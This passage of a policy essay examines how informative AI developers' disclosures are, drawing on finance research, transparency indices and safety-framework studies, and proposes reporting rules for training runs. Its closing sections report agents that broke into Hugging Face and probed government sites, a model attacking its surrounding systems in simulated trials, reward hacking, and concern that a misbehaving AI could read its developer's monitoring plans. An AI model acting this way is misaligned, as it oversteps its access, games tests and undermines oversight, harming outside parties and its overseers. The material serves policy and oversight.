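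Written announcements affect prices too. *Extracting the Structure of Press Releases for Predicting Earnings Announcement Returns* (Wu, Akin and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 138,000 earnings press releases. It found the wording as informative about that day's share return as the earnings surprise (the difference between actual and expected earnings). It also found a self-serving bias in how managers explained results. Share prices had absorbed the content by the time the market opened, so an ordinary investor who read the release later that morning would have gained nothing by trading on it. A regulator doesn't have this problem, because an admission remains useful until somebody acts on it.

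*Do Fraudulent Firms Produce Abnormal Disclosure?* (Hoberg and Lewis, 2015), the most relevant of these studies for a regulator, compared the management's discussions of fraudulent companies with those of similar honest ones. Managers who were committing fraud boasted more about good performance and gave fewer details about where it came from. These differences also predicted fraud in cases the researchers had not used to build their model. So a dishonest narrative can still help a regulator if dishonest companies write differently from honest ones, but the regulator needs enough honest accounts to know what a normal one looks like.

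### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers turned text into numbers. Yin and Madelaine used topic modeling, which sorts a document's words into themes and records how much of the document each theme takes up. The method ignores word order, so it would produce nearly identical results for "our sales fell because a competitor cut its prices" and "a competitor's sales fell because we cut our prices", although they mean opposite things for the company. Many of the topics were also little more than industry labels, such as health care or energy, and a company's industry is little help in predicting whether next year will be better than this one.

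Kim and Nikolaev's method kept the context of each word. So did the method Siano (2022) used in *Contextualized News in Corporate Disclosures*, which treats a disclosure as a sequence of connected elements rather than stand-alone words. In their press release study, Wu and colleagues tried both approaches on the same documents and found that FinBERT, a version of BERT adapted to financial language, predicted returns better than word-counting methods. This supports the view that Yin and Madelaine's poor result came partly from their method, and they say themselves that newer language models might do better.

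The studies also predicted different outcomes. A share price reflects what investors think, and tone may move it whether or not the company has become sounder. A safety regulator cares about what actually happens, and next year's earnings are closer to that. But Kim and Nikolaev predicted earnings as well as returns, so the choice of outcome can't fully explain why the results differ. The forecast horizon may matter too, because managers often write about plans that will take several years. Yin and Madelaine note that a forecast for the next year alone might miss the value of such text.

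Yin and Madelaine's study probably understates the value of the text because of the companies it covers. It uses the S&P 500, whose large companies are followed by many analysts, whereas the text of earnings calls mattered more for companies in which large institutions held fewer shares. The study also uses the February 2024 list of companies in the index for every earlier year, so it leaves out any company that went bankrupt in 2017, say, or shrank and dropped out of the index. The reports of these missing companies might have contained the most useful warnings.

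Text also adds less information when the reader already has more figures. Yin and Madelaine started from 21 financial variables, including profit margins, debt and the share price relative to earnings. Narratives contain figures of their own, so in a study that starts from only a few numbers, the prose may appear to add information that a longer list would have supplied. For the same reason, lawmakers who ask frontier developers for many paragraphs and few figures are likely to find the paragraphs informative, even where a table would have served them better.

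### How required text gets worse

Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, measured how much each company's management discussion differed from the previous year's. They reasoned that a discussion that hardly changes after significant economic changes at the company is potentially uninformative. They found that companies with larger changes in their business revised the text more, as the SEC intended. Over time, though, the revisions became smaller, and so did the stock market's reaction to them.

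*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined the annual reports (Form 10-K) of 10,452 US companies from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Boilerplate and repetition increased, and companies carried over more wording from one year to the next. The text became harder to read and less specific, referring less often to particular people, places, organizations, times or numbers. Numbers also made up a smaller share of the text.

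Dyer and colleagues sorted the text into 150 topics and found that 3 of them accounted for virtually all of the growth: how companies estimate the current value of their assets, how they control their internal processes, and what risks they face. Regulators had introduced new disclosure rules on all three, and the amount of text on each jumped in the year its rule took effect. Differences in company size, complexity and exposure to lawsuits did not explain the trend. The passages on these three topics contained more boilerplate and fewer specifics than the rest of the report.

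Even companies whose business had little to do with a rule wrote more on these subjects, often in especially generic text. They did this less for asset values, where they seem to have felt freer to say little if the subject was not important to them. The state AI laws could have the same effect, because they set ten fixed topics for every safety framework. A developer with nothing particular to report on a topic should be able to say so in one sentence.

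Dyer and colleagues say that they described the text and did not measure its usefulness. A longer report could still contain more information in total. They cite earlier research by Hope and others, who found that more specific accounts of risk produced larger market reactions and helped analysts assess risk. Brown and colleagues give an example of vague text: "A weakening economy could cause disruption to our sales growth." If the same company wrote that it expected sales to grow as fast this year as last, readers could check the forecast a year later.

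Some of the vagueness may be deliberate. Li's 2008 study of the readability of annual reports is the standard source for the idea that managers use complicated language to obscure poor results, and Yin and Madelaine cite it for this. Such obscurity is hard to measure. Researchers have most often used the Fog Index, a formula based on sentence length and the share of long words. *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014) proposes judging a document by whether it effectively communicates information that bears on the company's value. A developer that wrote only "Our model is safe" would pass the Fog Index but fail this second test.

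Software now reads many of these reports, and companies may be adapting to it. *Writing MD&A for Robots* (2025) describes research by Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who had AI models score 80 management's discussions from 20 large companies. The discussions became better suited to automated readers over time, and companies with weak finances scored higher on an index of manipulative language. The second finding is weaker than it looks because the index counts cheerful language despite poor financial results, a sign that companies with good results can't show. The sample is also small. Even so, a regulator that plans to sort developers' reports by software should expect developers to adapt their writing to it.

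### What a change of wording can reveal

If investors give less attention to changes in the text, the changes may have become less informative, or investors may be missing something. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) argue that investors are missing something. They compared each US company's quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with its earlier ones. They found no significant market reaction when a company filed a report with large changes, whereas Brown and Tucker had found a shrinking reaction. They also followed the share price for months after the filing.

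Companies that had changed their wording did worse. An investor who bought shares in the companies that had changed least, and bet against those that had changed most, would have earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard models of risk predict. For changes to the section on risk factors, it was as much as 1.88 points a month. Changed reports also predicted lower earnings and a greater chance of bankruptcy. Share prices fell only later, when the bad news came out in some other way.

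Baxter International, a maker of medical products, is their main example. Its annual reports had been similar from year to year until the one for 2009, filed in February 2010. The earlier report had warned of possible further charges for its Colleague infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs to patients. The new one described the possible charges as "substantial", said they could include "significant asset impairments", and mentioned the pump nearly three times as often. The share price did not react. About two months later, the New York Times reported that the Food and Drug Administration was tightening its rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20 percent in the two weeks around these articles.

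The pattern held across the whole market, regardless of a company's size or industry, so the evidence doesn't rest on one example picked because it fits. Cohen and colleagues classified 86 percent of the changes as negative in tone. They suggest this is because shareholders more often sue over bad news that a company left out, so its lawyers make sure that bad news goes in. The 14 percent of changes that were positive predicted higher returns.

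Cohen and colleagues think that investors missed the changes because of how the reports present them. A sales table puts last year's figure next to this year's, but the text has no such comparison, so a reader has to find last year's report and compare the two line by line. Few investors seem to do this. Cohen and colleagues cite a finding that investors downloaded the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after it came out, although some will have read it elsewhere.

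A regulator could solve this easily by requiring developers to mark and explain any changes since the last version. The EU's log of changes comes close. If California required a marked-up copy as well as a justification, a developer that replaced "we will not release" with "we will consider delaying release" would have to point out the change.

### What may not carry over to AI

The finance studies depend on having thousands of comparable companies. The drafters of the EU's safety rules expected only about 5 to 15 developers. Fifteen developers each releasing four models a year would take about 70 years to produce as many examples as Yin and Madelaine used to train their models, and even that many may have been too few. Hoberg and Lewis's method for detecting fraud would also fail, because a handful of developers is too few to establish what a normal account looks like.

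One advantage of having few reports is that a regulator's staff could read all 60 reports in a year, recognize an evasive answer and ask about it. Researchers used statistical models because nobody could read 75,991 companies' annual reports closely, and those models lose much of the meaning. An automated method's failure to find value in company reports is therefore only weak evidence that an expert reader would find none in a developer's.

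Companies also repeat the exercise every year in much the same form, so a change of wording stands out. A frontier developer, however, may change its tests, thresholds and model design between releases, so that most of the report is new each time and the important changes are hard to pick out. The regular summaries of internal use that the state laws require are easier to compare. If a developer sent in nearly the same summary four times in a row while its models improved greatly, the regulator would have reason to apply Brown and Tucker's test and ask why the text had barely changed.

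In finance, researchers can also check whether a text predicted later outcomes, because every listed company has a share price each trading day and reports earnings each quarter. Catastrophic failures of AI models are, with luck, too rare for such a check. Without a record of failures, nobody can find out whether developers with serious problems admit to them 70 percent of the time or 20 percent, and the value of the narratives in the invented example depended on that number. Near misses are more common and could partly substitute for failures, provided that developers report them. Share prices would be a poor substitute even for listed developers, because they reflect losses to shareholders and not the harm to everyone else.

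Finally, the figures in these studies came largely from audited accounts. Kim and Nikolaev found that text helps most when the figures are less reliable, but even the weaker figures in their sample came from companies with an auditor. Their finding may not extend to AI developers, whose figures are less reliable still. None of these researchers tested whether prose helps a reader when the same company writes both the prose and the figures and no outsider has checked either.

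## How informative are the documents that developers publish now?

Since 2025, several research groups have systematically read developers' documents and recorded what is in them, though researchers can't yet check the documents against later failures. The groups found that developers disclose a lot about release terms and rules of use and very little about how they built their models. Many safety commitments are too vague for an outsider to tell whether the developer kept them, and developers often change them without telling readers. None of the groups measured whether a document helped anyone make a better decision.

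### What developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses the compute it used in its final training run. Seven companies submitted their own answers. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled answers from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed on 89 percent of them. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

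The final average was 41 out of 100, but it varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Training data: size, languages, content | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Compute, energy and hardware | 26% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release terms and versions | 69% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |

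IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues infer from this spread that secrecy is largely a company's choice. But IBM's example is only partly relevant to frontier developers, because they have more to lose by telling rivals how they trained a model. IBM estimates that it spent about $10 million building its model, whereas the developers that disclosed least about compute probably used the most. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points available for data, compute and other inputs.

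Developers disclose more about tests, but seldom enough for anyone to repeat them. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts an outsider would need to run them again. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. Only four companies assessed risks before release and published the results at the time. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, and three of those published tests of whether the safeguards worked.

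The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two editions are hard to compare. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. The researchers also made some questions stricter, and half as many companies submitted reports. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian article that still treated the 2025 edition as current in October 2026, warns readers that the criteria changed. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

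Similar gaps appear in model cards, the short documents that accompany many models. *ES-Trace* (2026) scores the cards of 26 code-writing models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. Most cards neglected social and labor questions. Scores varied much more between model families than within them, which suggests that developers reuse a template from one release to the next.

### What companies tell their investors

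Investors rely more on company filings than on model cards. Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell studied companies' formal reports in *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, written for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups. They read more than 200 financial, sustainability and AI reports, all available by July 31, 2025, from 25 technology companies and 25 companies in other industries, and recorded which topics each company covered. They counted borderline cases as covered.

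Of the 50 companies, 84 percent mentioned the risk of failing to comply with laws on technology or liability, and 80 percent mentioned security breaches, data loss or system failures. Only 30 percent discussed the risks and opportunities of their customers' use of AI, and 20 percent discussed those of their suppliers' use. Allison-Hope and colleagues concluded that the companies' disclosures were stronger in quantity than in quality, gave no quantitative metrics, and did not formally cover the risks of specific AI models.

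A warning that 84 percent of companies give does little to distinguish them. Researchers found the same problem with boilerplate in financial reports. The review measured only coverage, and the reviewers based their judgement about quality on general observations. They also kept the companies anonymous, so readers can't compare the ratings with the filings.

An investor in a listed frontier developer would have to combine system cards with annual reports. A system card may give many test scores without explaining what they mean for the business. An annual report may describe threats to the business without naming the model or giving a figure that helps readers judge how serious those threats are.

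### Commitments too loose to check

A safety framework contains a developer's promises, so its precision matters more than the number of topics it covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each criterion from 0 percent (not mentioned) to 100 percent (fulfilled to the highest standard), and gives a firm commitment a higher score than a phrase such as "we may consider".

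The weighted scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent. The low scores partly reflect the standard, since a young industry would compare badly with aviation. But a developer that adopted the best existing commitment among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so developers could be far more specific using only commitments that a competitor had already made. Scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI, the researchers' organization, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

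The frameworks were especially weak on thresholds. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10 percent or less for setting numerical limits on dangerous capabilities. Many instead referred to "meaningful uplift", a significant increase in what an attacker could do, without defining "meaningful". None scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable target for its safeguards, such as allowing at most 1 percent of attempts to bypass them to succeed. OpenAI was more precise about AI that speeds up AI research. One of its thresholds is achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

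xAI's framework shows what readers lose when a developer removes a number. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Outsiders could point out the discrepancy only because the draft had been specific. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results.

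All twelve developers scored 0 percent on a commitment not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators. So when a developer reports that an outside firm tested its model, the developer's framework gives readers no assurance that the firm could publish an unwelcome result, though the scores don't show that any developer had interfered. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the part outside evaluators played, but not to disclose who controlled what those evaluators published.

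Stelling and colleagues stress that they assessed only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good or the developer followed it. A developer would therefore score badly if it had strong practices but its framework described them in little detail, and would score well if it made detailed promises and broke them.

### Changes that developers did not announce

A precise commitment is of little use if the developer can drop it without anyone noticing. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every version he could retrieve of the same twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published to explain its revisions. He divided each framework into individual commitments and traced each one from one version to the next. He counted a change as material if it altered any of six things:

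- what the commitment covered
- the threshold or event that triggered it
- who had to act
- how strong the obligation was
- what the developer would disclose
- what would follow from a result

Changing "must" to "may" was therefore material, and rewording a sentence with the same meaning was not.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Eight of the revisions he traced came with an explanation in prose or as a list, and they contained 392 material changes. Readers could identify 140 of these from the explanation. For another 134, the developer mentioned the general kind of commitment but not the particular change or its direction, and it did not mention the remaining 118 at all. Zhu counts both of the last two groups as silent changes under his strict standard (64 percent),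 but only the unmentioned changes under his lenient one (30 percent).

Developers' descriptions of their own revisions can mislead. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had concerned AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of progress in research. The revised version referred only to "historical rates", without the figure or the dates, but the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continuing to enable outside research and government access to its models. In the next version it kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and it did not mention this change in its twelve-item list of changes.

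Developers were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. Among the changes that came with an explanation, 70 percent of those that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment were silent under the strict standard, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. This difference doesn't prove that anyone meant to conceal bad news, because the people who write the explanations may simply be more interested in what they have added, but the effect on readers is the same. Developers' explanations therefore seem to favor good news, whereas Cohen and colleagues found that most changes of wording in company filings were negative.

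Prose explanations omitted 70 percent of changes and itemized lists omitted 61 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only eight revisions. Longer explanations did not clearly cover more of the changes, though those with more separate items tended to. The only reliable form was a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions in full, and the redline showed all five material changes. Anthropic's two written explanations of the same revision omitted two of the five.

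The 64 percent figure is uncertain. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed the disputed and doubtful cases. Other runs and versions of Claude checked the coding, but no other person coded the documents independently. On a sample of 50 items, two of these models produced strict rates of 52 and 55 percent, compared with 58 percent from Zhu's coding. When he counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the rate fell to 49 percent. The calculation also leaves out xAI, which made 88 material changes in four revisions and explained none of them. Counting those as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent. By any of these counts, readers who relied on the developers' explanations would have missed about half or more of what changed.

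The Future of Life Institute's latest safety index shows a similar change, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Its evaluators said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, and no company received more than a C+.

### Did SB 53 change the documents?

Zhu split the eight explained revisions at January 1, 2026, when SB 53's duty to justify material changes took effect.

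| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict standard | Silent, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before SB 53 took effect** | **153** | **60%** | **23%** |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| **After SB 53 took effect** | **239** | **67%** | **35%** |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
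| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Developers announced a slightly smaller share of their changes after SB 53 took effect, but this is weak evidence about the law because the groups before and after it contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Under the strict standard, Anthropic's share of unannounced changes rose by 11 percentage points and Google DeepMind's fell by 27. The table therefore shows no sign that the law made revisions easier to follow, but eight revisions are too few to rule out an effect.

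The wording of the law gives little reason to expect a list of changes, because a developer can justify revising its framework at length without listing what it changed. In its largest revision, Anthropic explained in detail why it was loosening commitments that it had made regardless of what competitors did, but it never mentioned that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a log of how and why a framework changed, but a developer could satisfy that with a few general themes. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would take little work, since word processors produce redlines automatically.

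SB 53 seems to have prompted at least one new document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which closely follows the law's wording in promising a justification within 30 days of any material update. The framework also includes an itemized list of changes, which the law doesn't require. Anthropic had issued four versions by July 2026 but removed the earlier three from the website that hosts them, so readers can't check the list against the earlier text. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits from its main framework into this document, and didn't mention the move when it explained the revision.

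xAI's most recent revision is harder to reconcile with the law. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the company made 44 material changes to its framework, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and Zhu found no explanation of any kind. If SB 53 covered xAI when it published the new version, the company should have published a justification.

Evidence on the other documents will take longer. Wan and colleagues published their scores in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so their next edition could show whether developers now disclose more, if it keeps enough of the same questions. They found that signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because the signatories published more about topics such as usage policies. The difference may be due more to which companies chose to sign than to the effect of signing. Stelling and colleagues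 intend to keep their criteria fixed and could apply them again to the frameworks developers have published since January.

### Did the documents help anyone decide?

These researchers measured whether information was present, how specific it was and whether readers could see changes to it. They did not follow any regulator, customer or evaluator who used a developer's document to make a decision. The qualities they measured make a document easier to use, but a developer could score well on all of them without telling a regulator anything that would justify an investigation. In the earlier example of a regulator deciding whether to investigate, the narrative had value only if developers with serious problems admitted to unresolved causes more often than other developers did. The researchers did not count such admissions or compare them with what happened later.

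The best evidence that readers can influence developers is about what developers disclose. At the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they were doing so. Wan and colleagues asked the 13 companies in their index about this, and some answered with information they had not published before. By the end, 8 of the 13 had disclosed their security measures. Like analysts on an earnings call, the researchers learned more by asking a specific question than they would have from the companies' published documents alone.

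An experiment could directly test how developers' explanations affect decisions. Researchers could give two groups of experienced buyers or regulators the same test scores for several models, and give one group the developers' explanations as well. They would then ask both groups which models they would buy or investigate, and compare the answers with the models' known faults. The models could be older ones whose problems have since come to light, so researchers would not have to wait for a catastrophe.

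## What should a developer have to say about a training run?

No US state requires a developer to report on a training run as such, and the EU does not require a Model Report until the model goes on the market. An American developer could stop a run because the model was behaving dangerously, restart it a month later and finish it. The developer would not have to tell the state why it stopped or restarted the run unless the behavior counted as a reportable incident or affected its confidential summary of internal use.

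The usual figure for a training run is its total compute. Belfield (2025) explains in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that this figure is useful for checking other claims. Researchers have found rough relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. If a developer plans a much larger run than its last one but forecasts only a slightly better model, a regulator has reason to ask why.

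A reader can't tell from the total training compute how a run went. Training uses no compute while it is paused, so a run that stopped for a month can have the same total as one that went to plan. The total wouldn't change if the developer gave the model internet access halfway through, or if its engineers started using an unfinished version to write code. Training compute is also an incomplete guide to what the finished model can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) points out that extra computation while a model works on a task can raise its abilities far beyond what its training compute suggests.

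### When a report should be due

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for results the developer wants. During RL, a model may run code and use software tools for hours, so it can do damage before anyone releases it. A disclosure requirement based only on the size of each run would cover pre-training but might miss a short RL run that greatly changed what the model could do.

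*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that developers report on a model they use internally if it is riskier than anything they have released. The model might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes it harder to rule out harmful goals. Fixing a bug in one of its tools would not require a report.

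Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if the public can use the same model. Delaney and colleagues would include a public model only if the internal version had greater abilities, wider access or weaker filters. The broader definition is better for training runs, because a model that writes faulty training data can damage its successor whether or not customers can also use it.

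Both definitions let the developer judge whether it has to report, and a company may read such a rule narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California and EU rules, applies its risk process to internally deployed models only "in some cases". A compute threshold leaves less room for interpretation. A law could use both triggers, covering any run that takes a model over the threshold and any later run that is meant to make such a model substantially more capable or that gives it new tools or access.

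The proposals also differ on timing. Belfield wants information before a run begins, so outside evaluators can reserve staff and governments can prepare for what the model might do. Delaney and colleagues want a new report within 14 days if events undermine the developer's argument that the model is safe, and a quarterly report otherwise. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

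Quarterly reports alone would be too slow. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic was using an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. Those six weeks could fall entirely between two quarterly reports. For a pause in training, even a 14-day reporting deadline is too long. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and under a 14-day deadline a regulator might not have heard about it until the day training resumed.

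None of the three proposals lists a pause or a restart as a separate item. A specification that combined the proposals and added pauses and restarts might look like this, with the existing quarterly summaries as a backstop.

| Report | When it is due | Figures | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the run starts | Expected dates, compute and amount of data; longest session the model may run unsupervised | Purpose; expected abilities; changes since the last run; assumptions on which safety depends |
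| Pause notice | Within three days of stopping | Time of the stop; runs affected; share of each run completed | Reason for stopping; conditions for restarting |
| Restart notice | Before training resumes | Test results for each condition | Why the results are good enough, or why the developer is restarting without them |
| Internal-use notice | Before staff start using the model for their work | Number of users; share of the model's changes to training code that a person reviews | Tasks, permissions and safeguards |
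| Final account | Within 30 days of the end of the run | Actual dates, compute and data beside the planned ones; count of unexpected events by type | Departures from the plan; unexpected behavior; remaining doubts |

Most of this should cost little to compile. Belfield argues that a company already holds everything on his list, because nobody starts such an expensive run without a plan. Charnock and colleagues did not measure the cost, but they expect most of it to come from setting up the process. Developers train many short-lived variants, and the risk is that they would have to file for each one. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer report on only the riskiest of several similar models and explain why its argument for that model also covers the rest.

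### Who should receive it

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues propose sending information about current and upcoming training runs only to governments. They would share evaluation results, incidents and near misses more widely, with independent experts and with other developers that contribute reports. Belfield considers each item on his list separately. He would tell the public whether a developer's security meets its own commitments, but give the details of its defenses only to governments. He sees little reason to hide the names of outside evaluators, because developers already publish them in system cards. For dates, compute and data, he sets out the commercial cost and the public benefit without deciding between them.

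Delaying publication could resolve some of these cases. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could first tell regulators how an internal model relates to its public ones, and publish this a little later. The same approach would work for the plan of a training run. A rival could use the expected finishing date during training, but would gain much less from it after the model is on sale.

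The public should learn of a pause sooner. An investor in a listed developer would want to know that work on its next product had stopped, and a customer might have planned around the release date. The developer could immediately publish the date of the pause and the general reason for it, and share the details of any security gap only with the regulator until it had closed the gap.

Delaney and colleagues would have a company describe its defenses against its own staff in a confidential annex, because a disloyal employee could use the description to get around them. They are also concerned that a misbehaving AI system might read what its developer publishes about monitoring it.

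Readers of a redacted report can't judge how much the cuts matter, but an outsider who has seen the full version can tell them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, did this after examining the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a short statement that, except where noted, METR left out no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. A law could require the same kind of statement from whoever reviews a developer's account.

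### What the prose has to answer

The figures in the table need a form with fixed definitions. The prose should answer six questions.

1. What was the run for, and what did the developer expect the model to be able to do afterwards?
2. What did the developer change since the last comparable run?
3. Where did the run depart from the plan, and why?
4. Why did the developer pause, and what persuaded it to restart?
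5. What did the model do that the developer did not expect?
6. What did staff use the model for before its release, and who checked its work?

Belfield asks developers to forecast a model's abilities and say whether it will approach a risk threshold. The regulator can later compare the forecast with the test results. It should watch any developer that repeatedly underestimates its models' abilities, even if each model turns out to be safe.

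Kolt and colleagues answer the second question with a full description of each run, including its design, data, objectives and training methods. Asking developers what changed since the last run would be more useful, because a regulator comparing long documents could miss changes, as investors did.

Delaney and colleagues want a deliberately low threshold for reporting unexpected behavior, because the aim is to find warning signs. They would include reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the developer intended, for instance by writing code that passes its tests but doesn't work. A low threshold will produce many trivial entries, so developers should record the counts in the form and use the prose to describe the few events that changed what they thought.

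The internal-use proposals agree most closely on the last question. Under both, a developer would report what tasks the models do, how much people oversee them and how the company monitors them. One of the four disclosures Charnock and colleagues would ask for first is the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Delaney and colleagues would also ask whether the model can change the company's code and whether it can widen its own access.

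The two groups disagree more about the form of the answers. Charnock and colleagues offer a list of questions, which makes companies easier to compare. Delaney and colleagues want a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. The developer has to address whether the model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve. Arguments about opportunity, such as "the model can't reach the internet", are strongest when the developer regularly tries to break its own controls.

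A list of questions is easier to answer with boilerplate than a safety case is to write that way, but safety cases are harder to compare and give the developer more room to persuade. Delaney and colleagues therefore also ask for the strongest arguments against the developer's conclusion and a reason for each omission. The great advantage of a safety case is that its assumptions are explicit, so a single event can prove one wrong. A regulator could get most of the benefit of both by asking the six questions and requiring the plan to list the assumptions.

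One feature of their safety case is more doubtful. The developer would only have to show that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This standard becomes easier to meet if public models become more dangerous.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI stopped and restarted several kinds of training and internal use between July and September 2026. It explained these decisions in its own posts, which are a fair indication of what a developer discloses when no rule specifies the contents.

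The first account, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited use by the company's staff. Tests before that use had not caught these failures, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI wrote that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and it judged all those they missed to be of low severity. This answers the question about restarting better than most corporate prose would, because it describes the test. A regulator would still want to know how many situations OpenAI replayed and how many bad actions the safeguards missed.

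On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. The company was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It told one news outlet first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI gave the fullest explanation on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold.

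In its post, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not previously covered every training run in which models used tools. It described its new monitoring system and estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored. But it did not say when the two-week pause began or ended, how large the suspended run was, or what result would justify starting it. It said only that it wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended.

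The public probably learned of the two-week pause after it ended. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates OpenAI's first halt to July. If the two-week pause began then, it ended by August 14.

Two weeks after the August post, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the large run had restarted on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not report what the smaller experiments had shown about how the model in that run behaved, but it did publish encouraging tests of Astra itself. In a simulated version of the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, an earlier model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so these results are only indirect evidence about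 those versions.

OpenAI's statements left even basic facts about the run unclear. In August, it called the run "planned", which suggested that it had not begun, but in September it said it had "restarted" it. Its August post referred to one large run, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quoted the company as holding back "runs", and the September post used both the singular and the plural. An identifier for each run, with the dates on which it started, stopped and resumed, would have removed the confusion. A few figures could therefore have supplied much of what the public lacked in August, but OpenAI also left out something that needed prose, its reason for thinking that the large run had become safe enough to continue.

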